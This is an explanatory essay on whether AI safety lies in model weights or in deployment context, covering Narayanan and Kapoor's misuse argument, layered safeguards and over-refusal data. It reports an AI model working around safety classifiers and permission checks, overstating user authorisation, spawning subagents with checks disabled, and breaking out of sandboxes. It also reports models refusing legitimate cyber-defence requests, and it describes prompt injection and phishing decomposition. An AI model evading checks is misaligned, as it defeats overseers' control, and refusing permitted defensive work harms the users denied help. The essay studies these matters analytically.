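# Whether AI safety is a property of models or of deployment contexts

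## What does it mean to locate safety in a model or in its deployment?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers have reached no consensus on which topics belong to it. Much of the current work concerns large language models, neural networks that learn from very large bodies of text and then produce text, computer code or commands for other software. Such a model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which do nothing until someone runs them. A company turns the weights into a product by putting them on its servers, adding filters and account rules, and connecting them to tools such as a web browser. Its customers then use the product for purposes the company may never learn of. The deployment context consists of the users, their purposes, the tools, the permissions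 and the protections outside the model.

Researchers disagree about how much safety depends on a model's weights and how much on the context in which it is deployed. The dispute took its present form in 2024, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They challenged an assumption they found throughout the field, that a developer can test and train a model until it is safe and then release it. Companies act on this assumption when they pay experts to attack a model before release (red teaming), and policymakers do so when they look for an amount of training computation above which a model needs regulation. That May, Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on law and AI, replied with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*.

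The two titles appear to contradict each other, but whether they do depends on what each author wants to locate. That is easier to see by looking at the whole path from training to harm.

### The layers between training and harm

The weights are the innermost layer. They hold what the network learned from its training data, including what it learned about viruses or software flaws. A developer who wants to leave something out can remove the material from the data before training starts. The next layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the network further on examples of requests it should decline. This also changes the weights, so every copy of the model includes both layers.

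The provider runs the next three layers on its own servers: filters, access rules and account monitoring. Filters check what enters and leaves the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter against hacking in Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company released in September 2026. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the signals inside the network as it runs) on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversation, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it. Access rules determine who may use the product and which filters are switched on for them. Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single request reveals. For this purpose, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. By November, eligible customers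 could use the newest models with no data retention, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), while the 30 days still applied to other customers.

The remaining layers lie outside the provider's service. Downstream defences catch an attack on its way to the target or when it arrives. For example, an email scanner catches fraudulent messages, and a DNA synthesis company checks its orders for dangerous sequences. The last layer is the response after an attack, when victims repair their systems, prosecutors bring charges, and the provider closes the attacker's account or withdraws the product. A company that keeps its model's weights private can withdraw the model. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored it.

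In *AI Safety Part I*, the slides for a Stanford University course, Alex Stamos gives a similar order from a laboratory's perspective: a written specification of how the model should behave, then safety training, red teaming, deployment safeguards and live monitoring. Red teaming protects nobody by itself, but developers use it to learn how much protection the other layers must provide.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lack the middle safeguards in this chain. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer gets the weights and the refusal training, and can alter both, but the developer's filters, access rules and monitoring don't apply. Downstream defences and the response after an attack remain.

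### Misuse, accident and misalignment

How much each layer matters depends on how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. For example, a scammer has a model write an email about an urgent deadline, attaches malware, and sends it to an accountant. The model worked as its maker intended, and the fault lies in the scammer's purpose.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. Suppose a hospital uses a model to turn prescriptions into settings for a syringe pump. If the model misplaces a decimal point, the patient could get ten times the prescribed dose.

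A system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Anthropic found cases of this when it monitored its own staff's work with Claude Mythos 5.1. Rarely, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subagents (copies that take on part of a task) with permission checks disabled. Together, they made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own, but nobody had asked it to go around the checks.

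CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI* reports a different scheme, which groups accidents and misalignment together as "malfunctions", a category that runs from faulty products and bias to loss of control over autonomous systems. Separating the two is more useful for asking where safety resides, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Double-checking doses, for example, will not stop a model that switches off permission checks. Some cases fall between misuse and misalignment. In a prompt injection, an attacker misuses an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page it will read, and the agent then acts in a misaligned way by working against its own user.

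Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They think their argument also applies to accidents and several other failures, though less strongly, but they do not develop it for those cases.

### Three claims under one title

Their title can stand for a claim about harm, a claim about testing or a claim about intervention, and the essay contains all three.

The claim about harm concerns what makes an outcome bad. An honest office could have sent the swindler's email word for word. The email is harmful because of its attachment and the sender's purpose, neither of which is in the text or in the model.

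The claim about testing concerns what an examiner can find out. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, with a few exceptions, "AI safety questions cannot be asked and answered at the levels ...". Such questions make sense only once a context is specified.

The claim about intervention is that defences against misuse should be placed primarily outside the model, above all at the downstream sites where attackers use its outputs.

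The essay presents the last of these as a corollary of the others, but one of its footnotes shows that it does not follow from them alone. Sexual images of a real person do her a distinctive wrong when she has not consented, and a model cannot determine whether she has. The harm therefore depends entirely on context, as it does with the email. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed such images as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that they fit it perfectly. Yet they consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off, and the developer of a closed model can try to enforce that refusal in the model itself. So a person can believe that the harm depends entirely on context and still want the defence built into the model.

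The two claims are connected by the premise that the model cannot refuse the harmful uses without refusing many lawful ones that are too valuable to give up. The premise is plainly true for email, but Narayanan and Kapoor judge it false for nude images.

Harm that doesn't depend on context may also be best prevented outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI-generated child sexual abuse material as wrong however it is used, so no further context is needed to establish the harm. Whether refusal training or a filter on the model's outputs stops more of it is an open practical question. The filter may well stop more, but that wouldn't show that the harm depends on context.

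Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, explicitly treats the slogan as a claim about intervention. He argues that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that "it sometimes makes sense to perform safety interventions at the model level". He thinks other interventions belong at the level of the system or the deployment context, that finding the best place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements ruling out one level or another do not help. He also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor make a number of important points.

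On this reading, his reply does not affect the claim about harm, and the two sides disagree less about intervention than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their claim with "primarily", allow exceptions, and say that red teaming and training models to refuse are not useless. The remaining disagreement is about how large the exceptions are and which harms fall under them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a developer who wanted to be sure a model could not help bioterrorists would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. They meant this to show the limits of trying to make the model itself safe. Anthropic came close to doing this in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and set the product to hand most biology and chemistry requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic conceded that the safeguard was overly broad and said it hoped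 to narrow it. Handing a request to a weaker model hinders a lawful user much less than refusing it does, which makes a broad safeguard easier to justify.

That safeguard was a filter, and filters fit neither title well. A filter is separate from the model's weights, so it is not strictly a defence in the model. But a filter that reads only one conversation has hardly more context than the model does, and is just as unable to tell an honest email from a scammer's. The argument from missing context is therefore as strong against such filters as it is against refusals. It weakens only where the provider adds information that the conversation lacks, such as a verified identity or the account's history.

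### Hazard, risk and the safety of components

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices asked whether safety belongs to a part or to the whole system long before anyone asked this about AI. They distinguish a hazard, which is a situation that could cause harm, from a risk. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump as a hazard. Risk is usually defined as the likelihood of the harm combined with its severity. A pump set to the wrong rate is a hazard even in a storeroom, but it poses a serious risk only when it is attached to a patient.

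In symbols, let m stand for a model's weights, d for its deployment context, and h for each harm that might occur. Then

R(m, d) = Σ p(h | m, d) × s(h)

where p is the probability of the harm given that model in that context, s is its severity, and the sum runs over all the harms. The weights enter the formula, and so does the deployment. To call safety a property of the model would mean, strictly, that R comes out the same, or at least acceptably low, whatever d is.

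Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known statement of the traditional view in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way parts interact. Inspecting a single valve can show how reliable it is, but not whether the plant is safe, because even a plant full of reliable valves can blow up if they open in the wrong order.

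McDermid, Jia and Habli call this tradition "downstream" safety. Its central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. They give the example of a humanoid robot, whose safety can't be judged without knowing where it will be used. In a care home it works among frail people who may move unpredictably, so the controls include limits on the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

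McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety to mean AI companies' work on general models, which mostly measures capabilities with little regard to application. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets thresholds for a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues reply that such autonomy could be harmful, useful, or as harmless as generating pictures of cats, and that from the downstream point of view, nobody can assess its benefit or risk outside an application. In their terms, then, such a capability is not a hazard on its own.

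All this supports the claims about harm and testing. It gives much less support to the claim about intervention, because safety engineers put many of their controls into components, as with the robot's built-in force limit. They start from a hazard of the whole system, trace it to the parts that could cause it, and write requirements for those parts, such as a backup or more rigorous software checks. An engineer can therefore be certain that safety belongs to the system and still spend most of the budget on one component.

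This method is hard to apply to a language model because it relies on the engineer knowing which system the component is for. Car makers do have a procedure for analysing a part without its vehicle, and one of the three York researchers advised on such an analysis of a flat electric motor. The motor might drive each wheel, the two rear wheels, or an axle, and having to cover every arrangement made the work harder than analysing an actual design. The motor had only a handful of possible positions, but nobody can list every system in which a general-purpose model might be used.

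McDermid and colleagues describe a type of argument for AI safety cases based on inability, meaning that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If that is true, it holds in every realistic deployment, so there is no need to list the deployments. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous does not show that every deployment is dangerous, because the danger still depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

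Engineers in this tradition also warn that layered safeguards protect less when they share a weakness. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if the same disguise fools both. Engineers call this shared failure a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues propose using the concept to assess AI guardrails.

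### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights, so they are the same model deployed in two ways. Fable is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards and went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A statement that is true of one product and false of the other must therefore be about deployment.

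| Statement | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights hold the skill to write working attacks on a browser | True | True |
| The product gives a hacker more help than Opus 4.8 does | False, unless he defeats the filters | True |
| Refusal training makes it decline many malicious requests | True | True |
| It cannot replace a leading expert in the design of new biological weapons | True, in Anthropic's judgement | True, in Anthropic's judgement |
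| It sometimes works around permission checks | Very probably | True |
| Anyone may use it | True | False |

The evidence on browser attacks comes from a test with Firefox 147. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, a set of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, and asked for an attack that would read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. The test version of Firefox lacked the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so even this result is specific to one setting. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's filters fired consistently across its hacking tests. When they fire, most of its interfaces pass the request to Opus 4.8, and Fable's performance on these tasks is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. The table's entry for Fable is accurate as long as the filters work, and Anthropic describes defeating them as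 extremely difficult, though not impossible.

The row on biological weapons is an example of the inability argument. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the scarce experts needed to design a new weapon, partly because it rarely has original ideas and makes mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Fable is the same model with more restrictions, so the judgement also applies to it. But Anthropic treats the model as able to help a person with basic technical training with known weapons. It puts the risk of catastrophe at "low, but still not negligible" because of Anthropic's filters, access controls, and security against theft of the weights. This estimate is about R, and it would be false if the same weights were available for public download.

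How a model tends to act should depend on its weights. In June, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. A comparison with the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, suggests how much these tendencies can differ between models. Help Net Security reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. Most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Because the models took the same test, a drop this large most likely comes from training, though Help Net Security's summary does not give the cause.

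Even a disposition that belongs to a model's weights can only be observed in a particular context. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of both 5.2 models than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Refusals also vary with the setting. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to each conversation, than without those instructions.

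Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference between the two November products is again the looser safeguards on Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. But Anthropic also limited the underlying model during training by holding back its gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. A vetting programme cannot give trusted customers access to those gains, because the limit is in the weights that both products share.

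Statements that are true of Fable alone hold only as long as Anthropic keeps the weights private. A thief who copied the weights would have the network and its refusal training, but neither Fable nor Mythos. Anthropic sees a similar danger in distillation, or training another model on Claude's outputs, which it says can reproduce the capabilities without the safeguards.

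## Why do some researchers argue that misuse cannot be prevented inside the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the argument twice. They first set it out in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, a short essay with three examples, which their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, still listed in 2026. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a much longer essay of theirs, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, with a section on misuse that restates the argument and adds to it. Neither version numbers its steps, but the reasoning runs like this:

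1. Whether an AI output does harm depends on facts about its use, such as who sends it, to whom, and with what attached.
2. An attacker chooses what to show the model and can leave those facts out.
3. The attacker's request can therefore look exactly like a lawful user's.
4. A model that receives two identical requests has no basis for treating them differently.
5. So it must either refuse everyone who makes that kind of request or help the attacker along with the rest.
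6. For most kinds of request, refusing everyone would cost too much.
7. So the model will help some attackers.
8. The main defences against misuse must therefore stand outside the model.

### Three requests and the facts they leave out

In a small experiment on phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive emails aimed at a particular person using only public information about that person. An email to an accountant about a deadline, for example, is part of an attack if the attached file carries malware, but the attacker has no reason to show the model that file. To prevent these emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails at all, which would also stop marketing departments from using it for theirs.

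"AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an attacker can also hide the purpose by dividing up the work. A phishing campaign involves scanning social media profiles, picking targets, writing the messages and using stolen passwords to get into accounts. According to the essay, none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the harm comes from the combination, which exists only in the attacker's own code. That is convincing for reading profiles and writing messages, but much less so for using stolen passwords. A security tester may do that with permission, yet a model could reasonably treat the request as suspect. The attacker can avoid asking the model by writing ordinary software for that step. But someone who hands the whole campaign to a single AI agent shows the model the combination.

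Peppin, Reuel, Kapoor and colleagues noted in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) that biological risk has become a major focus of efforts to govern AI. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that instructions for creating pathogens were already on the internet and that the hard parts came afterwards: obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Someone working through those steps would mostly ask what any synthetic biologist might ask. The model lacks information about the purpose of the project, which no single question about keeping a cell culture alive would reveal.

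Some researchers argue that a developer who wanted to be sure of preventing misuse would have to block all bioengineering, because most of the questions an attacker would ask look innocent. But a model can fall short of certainty and still be useful. It can refuse the questions that don't look innocent with little inconvenience to other biologists, which might stop some would-be attackers. The researchers' claim that a model adds little to what is already on the internet has held up less well than their point that misuse depends on context, since Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help a person with basic technical training work towards known weapons.

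The third case is disinformation. Even if a model never produced a false statement, a propagandist could have it summarise real news stories accurately and then add the misleading part himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. For example, a true story about someone who died soon after a vaccination misleads when it is posted with a caption blaming the vaccine. The model has no information about what will accompany its summary when it is posted. Even a person who saw the finished post might not be able to determine whether it was misleading, because that is more a question of judgement than whether a program is malware.

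### Misuse that breaks no rule

The rules allow all of these requests, so none of them needs a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get a model past its refusal training. In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call jailbreaks potentially fixable, but their argument concerns requests that the rules allow. A model immune to jailbreaks would still write the email about the deadline, answer the question about cell cultures and summarise the news story. It would also write an essay for a student whose teacher had forbidden the use of AI, because it cannot know that the essay is homework.

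Intelligence helps a model detect misuse when the request contains clues, but it can't recover a fact that the attacker has left out. How well models use those clues is an empirical question. A reader commented under the essay that a model supposedly as intelligent as a person should be able to discern what a person is using it for, but a human copywriter who received the same brief would write the email too.

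The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is less careful about this distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor begin its section on misuse by calling refusal training extremely brittle, then say the limitation is inherent because the model often lacks context. Brittleness and missing context are separate problems. A successful jailbreak means the developer failed to enforce a rule, but in the case of the phishing email there is no suitable rule to enforce. The argument from context therefore doesn't depend on how easy jailbreaks are.

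### When attackers can copy lawful users

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It starts from a list of the answers a system could give to one request, including a refusal. Each answer a has a value u_B(a) for a lawful user and a value u_M(a) for an attacker who puts it to the worst use under consideration, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's example is a request to analyse a software vulnerability, which might come from a security tester or an intruder. The scores below are only an illustration.

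| Answer | Value to the tester | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on limiting the damage | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the flaw, without a working attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete working attack | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Let q be the average value that lawful users must receive, and let μ(a) be the probability with which the system gives answer a. The least help that must then reach attackers is

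Γ(q) = min Σ μ(a) × u_M(a), over every μ for which Σ μ(a) × u_B(a) ≥ q

If testers must get 0.7, the system can give everyone the explanation, and intruders get 0.3. If testers must get 0.85, the best it can do is give the explanation half the time and the complete attack the other half, and intruders get 0.625.

The theorem shows that a system can't do better by asking questions before it answers, provided that an attacker can send the same request as a lawful user, claim the same job and answer the follow-up questions in the same way. Such an attacker produces the same conversations with the same probabilities, and so receives the same mix of answers. That mix must be worth at least q to lawful users, and Γ(q) is defined as the least help that any such mix gives attackers, so more questions, cleverer filters or randomised decisions can't reduce the help below Γ(q). If every useful answer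 has some use for an attacker, Γ(q) is also above zero. It is at least ρ × q, where ρ is the lowest ratio of u_M to u_B among the useful answers.

This confirms the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning but corrects the fifth step, in which the model can only refuse everyone or help everyone. For the software flaw, the model can give intermediate answers that provide most of what the tester needs and rather less of what the intruder needs. For an ordinary email, no such intermediate answer exists, because the same text is about as useful to a swindler as to an office manager. Γ(q) is therefore close to q, and making the model more useful to lawful users also makes it more useful to swindlers.

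The theorem describes the worst case, in which an attacker imitates lawful users well. Its u_M measures how much help an answer contains when the system releases it, not the likelihood or severity of harm.

### Giving the model more context

If a model can't prevent misuse because it doesn't know the user's intent, giving it extensive access to the user's personal information could help it guess better. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, with the example of a chatbot that reads the user's web search history to judge whether a request is malicious.

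Some researchers object to letting a model check users' private records before it helps them, because this breaks the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each person or program only the access its job requires. The rule limits what anyone can steal or damage after a break-in. A chatbot that reads a user's private records before agreeing to draft an email has far more access than it needs, and an attacker who hijacked it could extract those records. A check meant to stop users from misusing the model would therefore make them less safe. These researchers also object that the design takes safety decisions away from users and the businesses that deploy AI, and gives them to a system that follows one company's policy.

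The objection is strong against broad access to personal data. Such access also wouldn't work well against attackers who prepare, since they could open a new account with an innocent history. The objection is much weaker against a request for one specific fact. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users. The provider and experts in the field first define categories of sensitive content, and a classifier then checks whether each model output falls into one of them. If it does and the user isn't authorised for that category, the system responds in proportion, from keeping more detailed logs to refusing. A user who asks about the surface proteins of a virus would get the answer if she had the required biosafety certificate, and would otherwise be prompted to complete verification.

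A certificate discloses far less about a user than a search history, so this design is compatible with least privilege. It also partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because the check is in the provider's system rather than the model's weights, although it is not a downstream defence. However, a certificate only shows who someone is, and a certified biologist can still have bad intentions. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* therefore calls for evidence that attackers cannot copy and that relates to how the answer is actually used. It is also hard to imagine what certificate someone should need for an ordinary task such as writing an email.

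Narayanan and Kapoor do favour having providers gather context by monitoring accounts for misuse after it happens. In the 2024 essay they call this a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. An account may have made hundreds of requests, which give an analyst much more evidence than a single request. The analyst can also work backwards from a past attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used model-generated text. Fear of losing the account or being prosecuted may deter some people too. However, monitoring detects misuse only after the attacker has received the model's help. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it. The small exception they named was a blog post about Microsoft and OpenAI's efforts to disrupt hacking groups.

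### What the argument leaves to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the argument to every kind of misuse. They think it is important to train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. The argument does not apply there because no information the model lacks could make the output acceptable.

They put memorised copyrighted text in the same group, but this exception looks less secure. Whether someone may reproduce a passage often depends on the purpose, such as quoting it in a review, and a model may not know that either.

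For sexual images made without consent, which Narayanan and Kapoor removed from their list of exceptions, the argument holds for five steps but fails at the sixth, because refusing all nude images harms lawful users far less than refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a difference in the relative harm of false positives (refusing lawful users) and false negatives (helping abusers).

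In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that alignment training, which shapes a model to behave as its developer intends, has reduced harmful and biased outputs and has been instrumental in making language models commercial products. They add that it can make misuse harder for casual attackers. The argument assumes that attackers conceal their purpose, but a person who asks outright for an email to steal a colleague's password has revealed it, and a refusal may be enough to make him give up. They don't estimate how many attackers are this open, and they complain in the same essay of a striking lack of knowledge about how attackers use AI.

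Removing a capability avoids the need for the model to judge anyone's intent. *Position* (2026) presents capability control as a goal separate from alignment. Alignment often depends on context and preferences, while capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when a user tries to get around them. Developers can impose these limits through the training data, through changes to the model's weights or internal representations, or through guardrails around the finished system. Each method has its own ways of failing when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them.

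Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to make a model "forget" dual-use skills, but for a different reason. They group these techniques with nonproliferation, meaning efforts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think that, with limited exceptions, such measures make society less able to cope with attacks. When a model forgets a skill, defenders lose it along with everyone else. That objection may be right, but the argument from missing context does not support it.

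### What red teams should look for

If a model can always be misused, a red team learns nothing by testing whether it can be. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using red teams for early warning instead, to find out what attackers could now do with the best available models so that defenders have time to prepare. A red team might test for a system that scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, extracts information and hides its traces without human help, or for a bot that can keep up a persuasive political conversation over a long period. Red teams would have to build these tools to test for them, which raises ethical problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computer security researchers have long faced the same problems and have generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for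 only attackers to have them.

They also recommend that outsiders lead this work. If a developer's red team gets a model to print dangerous information, the developer can train the behaviour away and avoid bad publicity. If the team uses the model to build a powerful hacking tool, the developer can't train the problem away and must admit to releasing the model anyway, so it would rather not find out. They say OpenAI stopped too early when it tested whether a language model gives people more information about biological threats than the internet does. They praise the comparison with the internet, but say the important question is whether AI can help someone obtain a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

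Outside evaluators have interests too. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor observed that until recently much of the evidence on biological risk had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations (charities that try to do the most good per dollar, several of which regard AI as a major danger). Members of a US House of Representatives committee had also complained that the government was not open about how it planned to fund outside evaluations.

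The prediction about incentives has not held everywhere. Anthropic published Mythos 5.1's near-perfect score on the company's own browser-attack test. It was able to do so partly because it could restrict Mythos to vetted partners, a response that Narayanan and Kapoor did not consider in that passage.

Red teams can also measure how hard a model is to misuse. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer feeds the estimate into a quantitative model of uplift, the extra ability that attackers gain from the AI, as part of an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to a low level. This argument is consistent with the claim that every model can be misused, because it concerns how much risk remains, and a safeguard that attackers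 sometimes defeat can still keep that risk low.

### From "not sufficient" to "not primary"

The argument from context shows that a model which serves lawful users will also help some attackers, so safeguards in the model are not sufficient. The eighth step, that the main defences must be outside the model, does not follow from this alone.

Suppose that 1,000 people attempt an attack. If refusals stop 20% of them and defences outside the model stop 90% of the rest, 80 succeed. If refusals instead stop 90% and outside defences stop 20% of the rest, 80 still succeed. In both cases the model lacks context and lets some attackers through, as the argument predicts, but in the second case the model is the main defence. The eighth step therefore holds only if defences outside the model stop more attacks than safeguards inside it, or stop them at a lower cost.

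For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect defences outside the model to work better than a refusal. An email scanner can inspect the link and the attachment, which the model never receives. Engineers have improved these scanners for decades, and they also work on emails written by people. The 2025 essay adds browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training. Neither essay gives rates for how many attacks these defences stop.

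The argument has less evidence behind it for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the risk is best addressed where people buy and screen the materials for a weapon, and that the defences that work against existing bioterrorism will also work against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Suppliers do see orders that the model does not. But defences that cope with a few competent attackers may not cope if AI makes many more people competent, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer no evidence on this point. They also note the long-standing argument that governments massively underinvest in pandemic prevention. They would welcome more spending prompted by fear of AI, but until that happens, the argument is a reason not to rely on those defences.

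The researchers who make this argument do not compare how well models and platforms can deal with true but misleading news. In 2024 they suggested detecting and labelling bot accounts, which would do nothing about a real person who posts an accurate story with a slanted caption. A platform has more context than the model, but it may be no better at judging whether the caption misleads.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give a more general reason for looking outside the model. A long chain of causes runs from a gain in AI capability to an effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan and Kapoor think efforts should concentrate on deployment, because benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI. Their argument shows that defences are possible outside the model, but not which defences work best. Training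 the model is also one of the points where people can intervene.

Another possible premise, which does not depend on context, is that attackers can use other models. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, guardrails are modestly effective on models that a company hosts, but sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already powerful enough for many purposes. If attackers can switch, a refusal achieves little, however much the model knows about them. The 2025 essay also warns that determined adversaries can train their own tools. This argument is strong for writing emails, which many open models can do, and weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do. For each kind of misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

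They also argue that restrictions at the source are harmful. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software, and a model trained to be bad at finding flaws would be useless for this work. Relying on restrictions, they say, leaves society exposed if someone leaks the weights and draws attention away from sturdier defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar case about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, warning that preoccupation with keeping out bad actors leads to a failure to harden infrastructure against new attacks.

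If attention to the model crowds out other defences, that would strongly support the eighth step. But both are claims about how institutions divide their money and attention, and neither is backed by measurements. Money that Anthropic doesn't spend on refusals will not pay for a hospital's email filter. Crowding out is more plausible among legislators, who can pass only a limited number of laws. Vetted access may even strengthen other defences, if it gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers have the same tools.

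The argument about leaked weights is the strongest of these, though it supports a narrower claim. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's refusals, but an email scanner will still work. Downstream defences are therefore the ones to rely on when all others have failed, but this doesn't show that they stop the most attacks under normal conditions.

Any comparison must also include the burden of downstream defences. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this burden on the rest of society is great. For example, now that any photograph or video might be AI-generated, people can't trust an image because it looks realistic, and everybody has to learn to check where it came from. They describe this as one of dozens of adjustments that people will have to make. The developer bears the burden of a refusal, through engineering work and lost customers,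 but most of the burden of other defences falls on the public. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should bear some of that burden, and that the law has no tool to make them do so.

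## How well can a model judge the purpose of a request?

A model that has only the text of a request can refuse a lawful user whose request resembles an attack, or help an attacker whose request looks lawful. Cybersecurity is a good field for measuring both mistakes because defenders study the same malware and software flaws that attackers use, and describe them in the same words.

### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

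At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help from these students. Because the contest was sanctioned and every request came from a defender, every refusal was a mistake. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3. They counted a response as a refusal if it declined, with or without an explanation, or gave only generic advice that avoided the details.

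The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. They refused more often for some of the most urgent work: 43.8% for system hardening (closing weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for responding to an intrusion. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with hacking.

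The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. But the published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words and that about seven in eight refusals involved requests without them, so these words can't explain most refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that knew only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The models were therefore mostly refusing requests whose overall meaning resembled an attack. Overall meaning is a better guide to purpose than single words, but a defender's question about how malware survives a restart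 still resembles an attacker's.

Some students told the model that they were on the "blue team", the defending side, or that they were taking part in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have mentioned it mainly when a task looked suspicious, which could by itself produce the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded the refused requests to leave the claim out, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The claim itself seems to account for most of the gap, unless the rewording changed something else that mattered. The models refused half of the requests that contained both a claim of authorisation and attack vocabulary, but the published rates imply only about ten such requests, too few to rely on.

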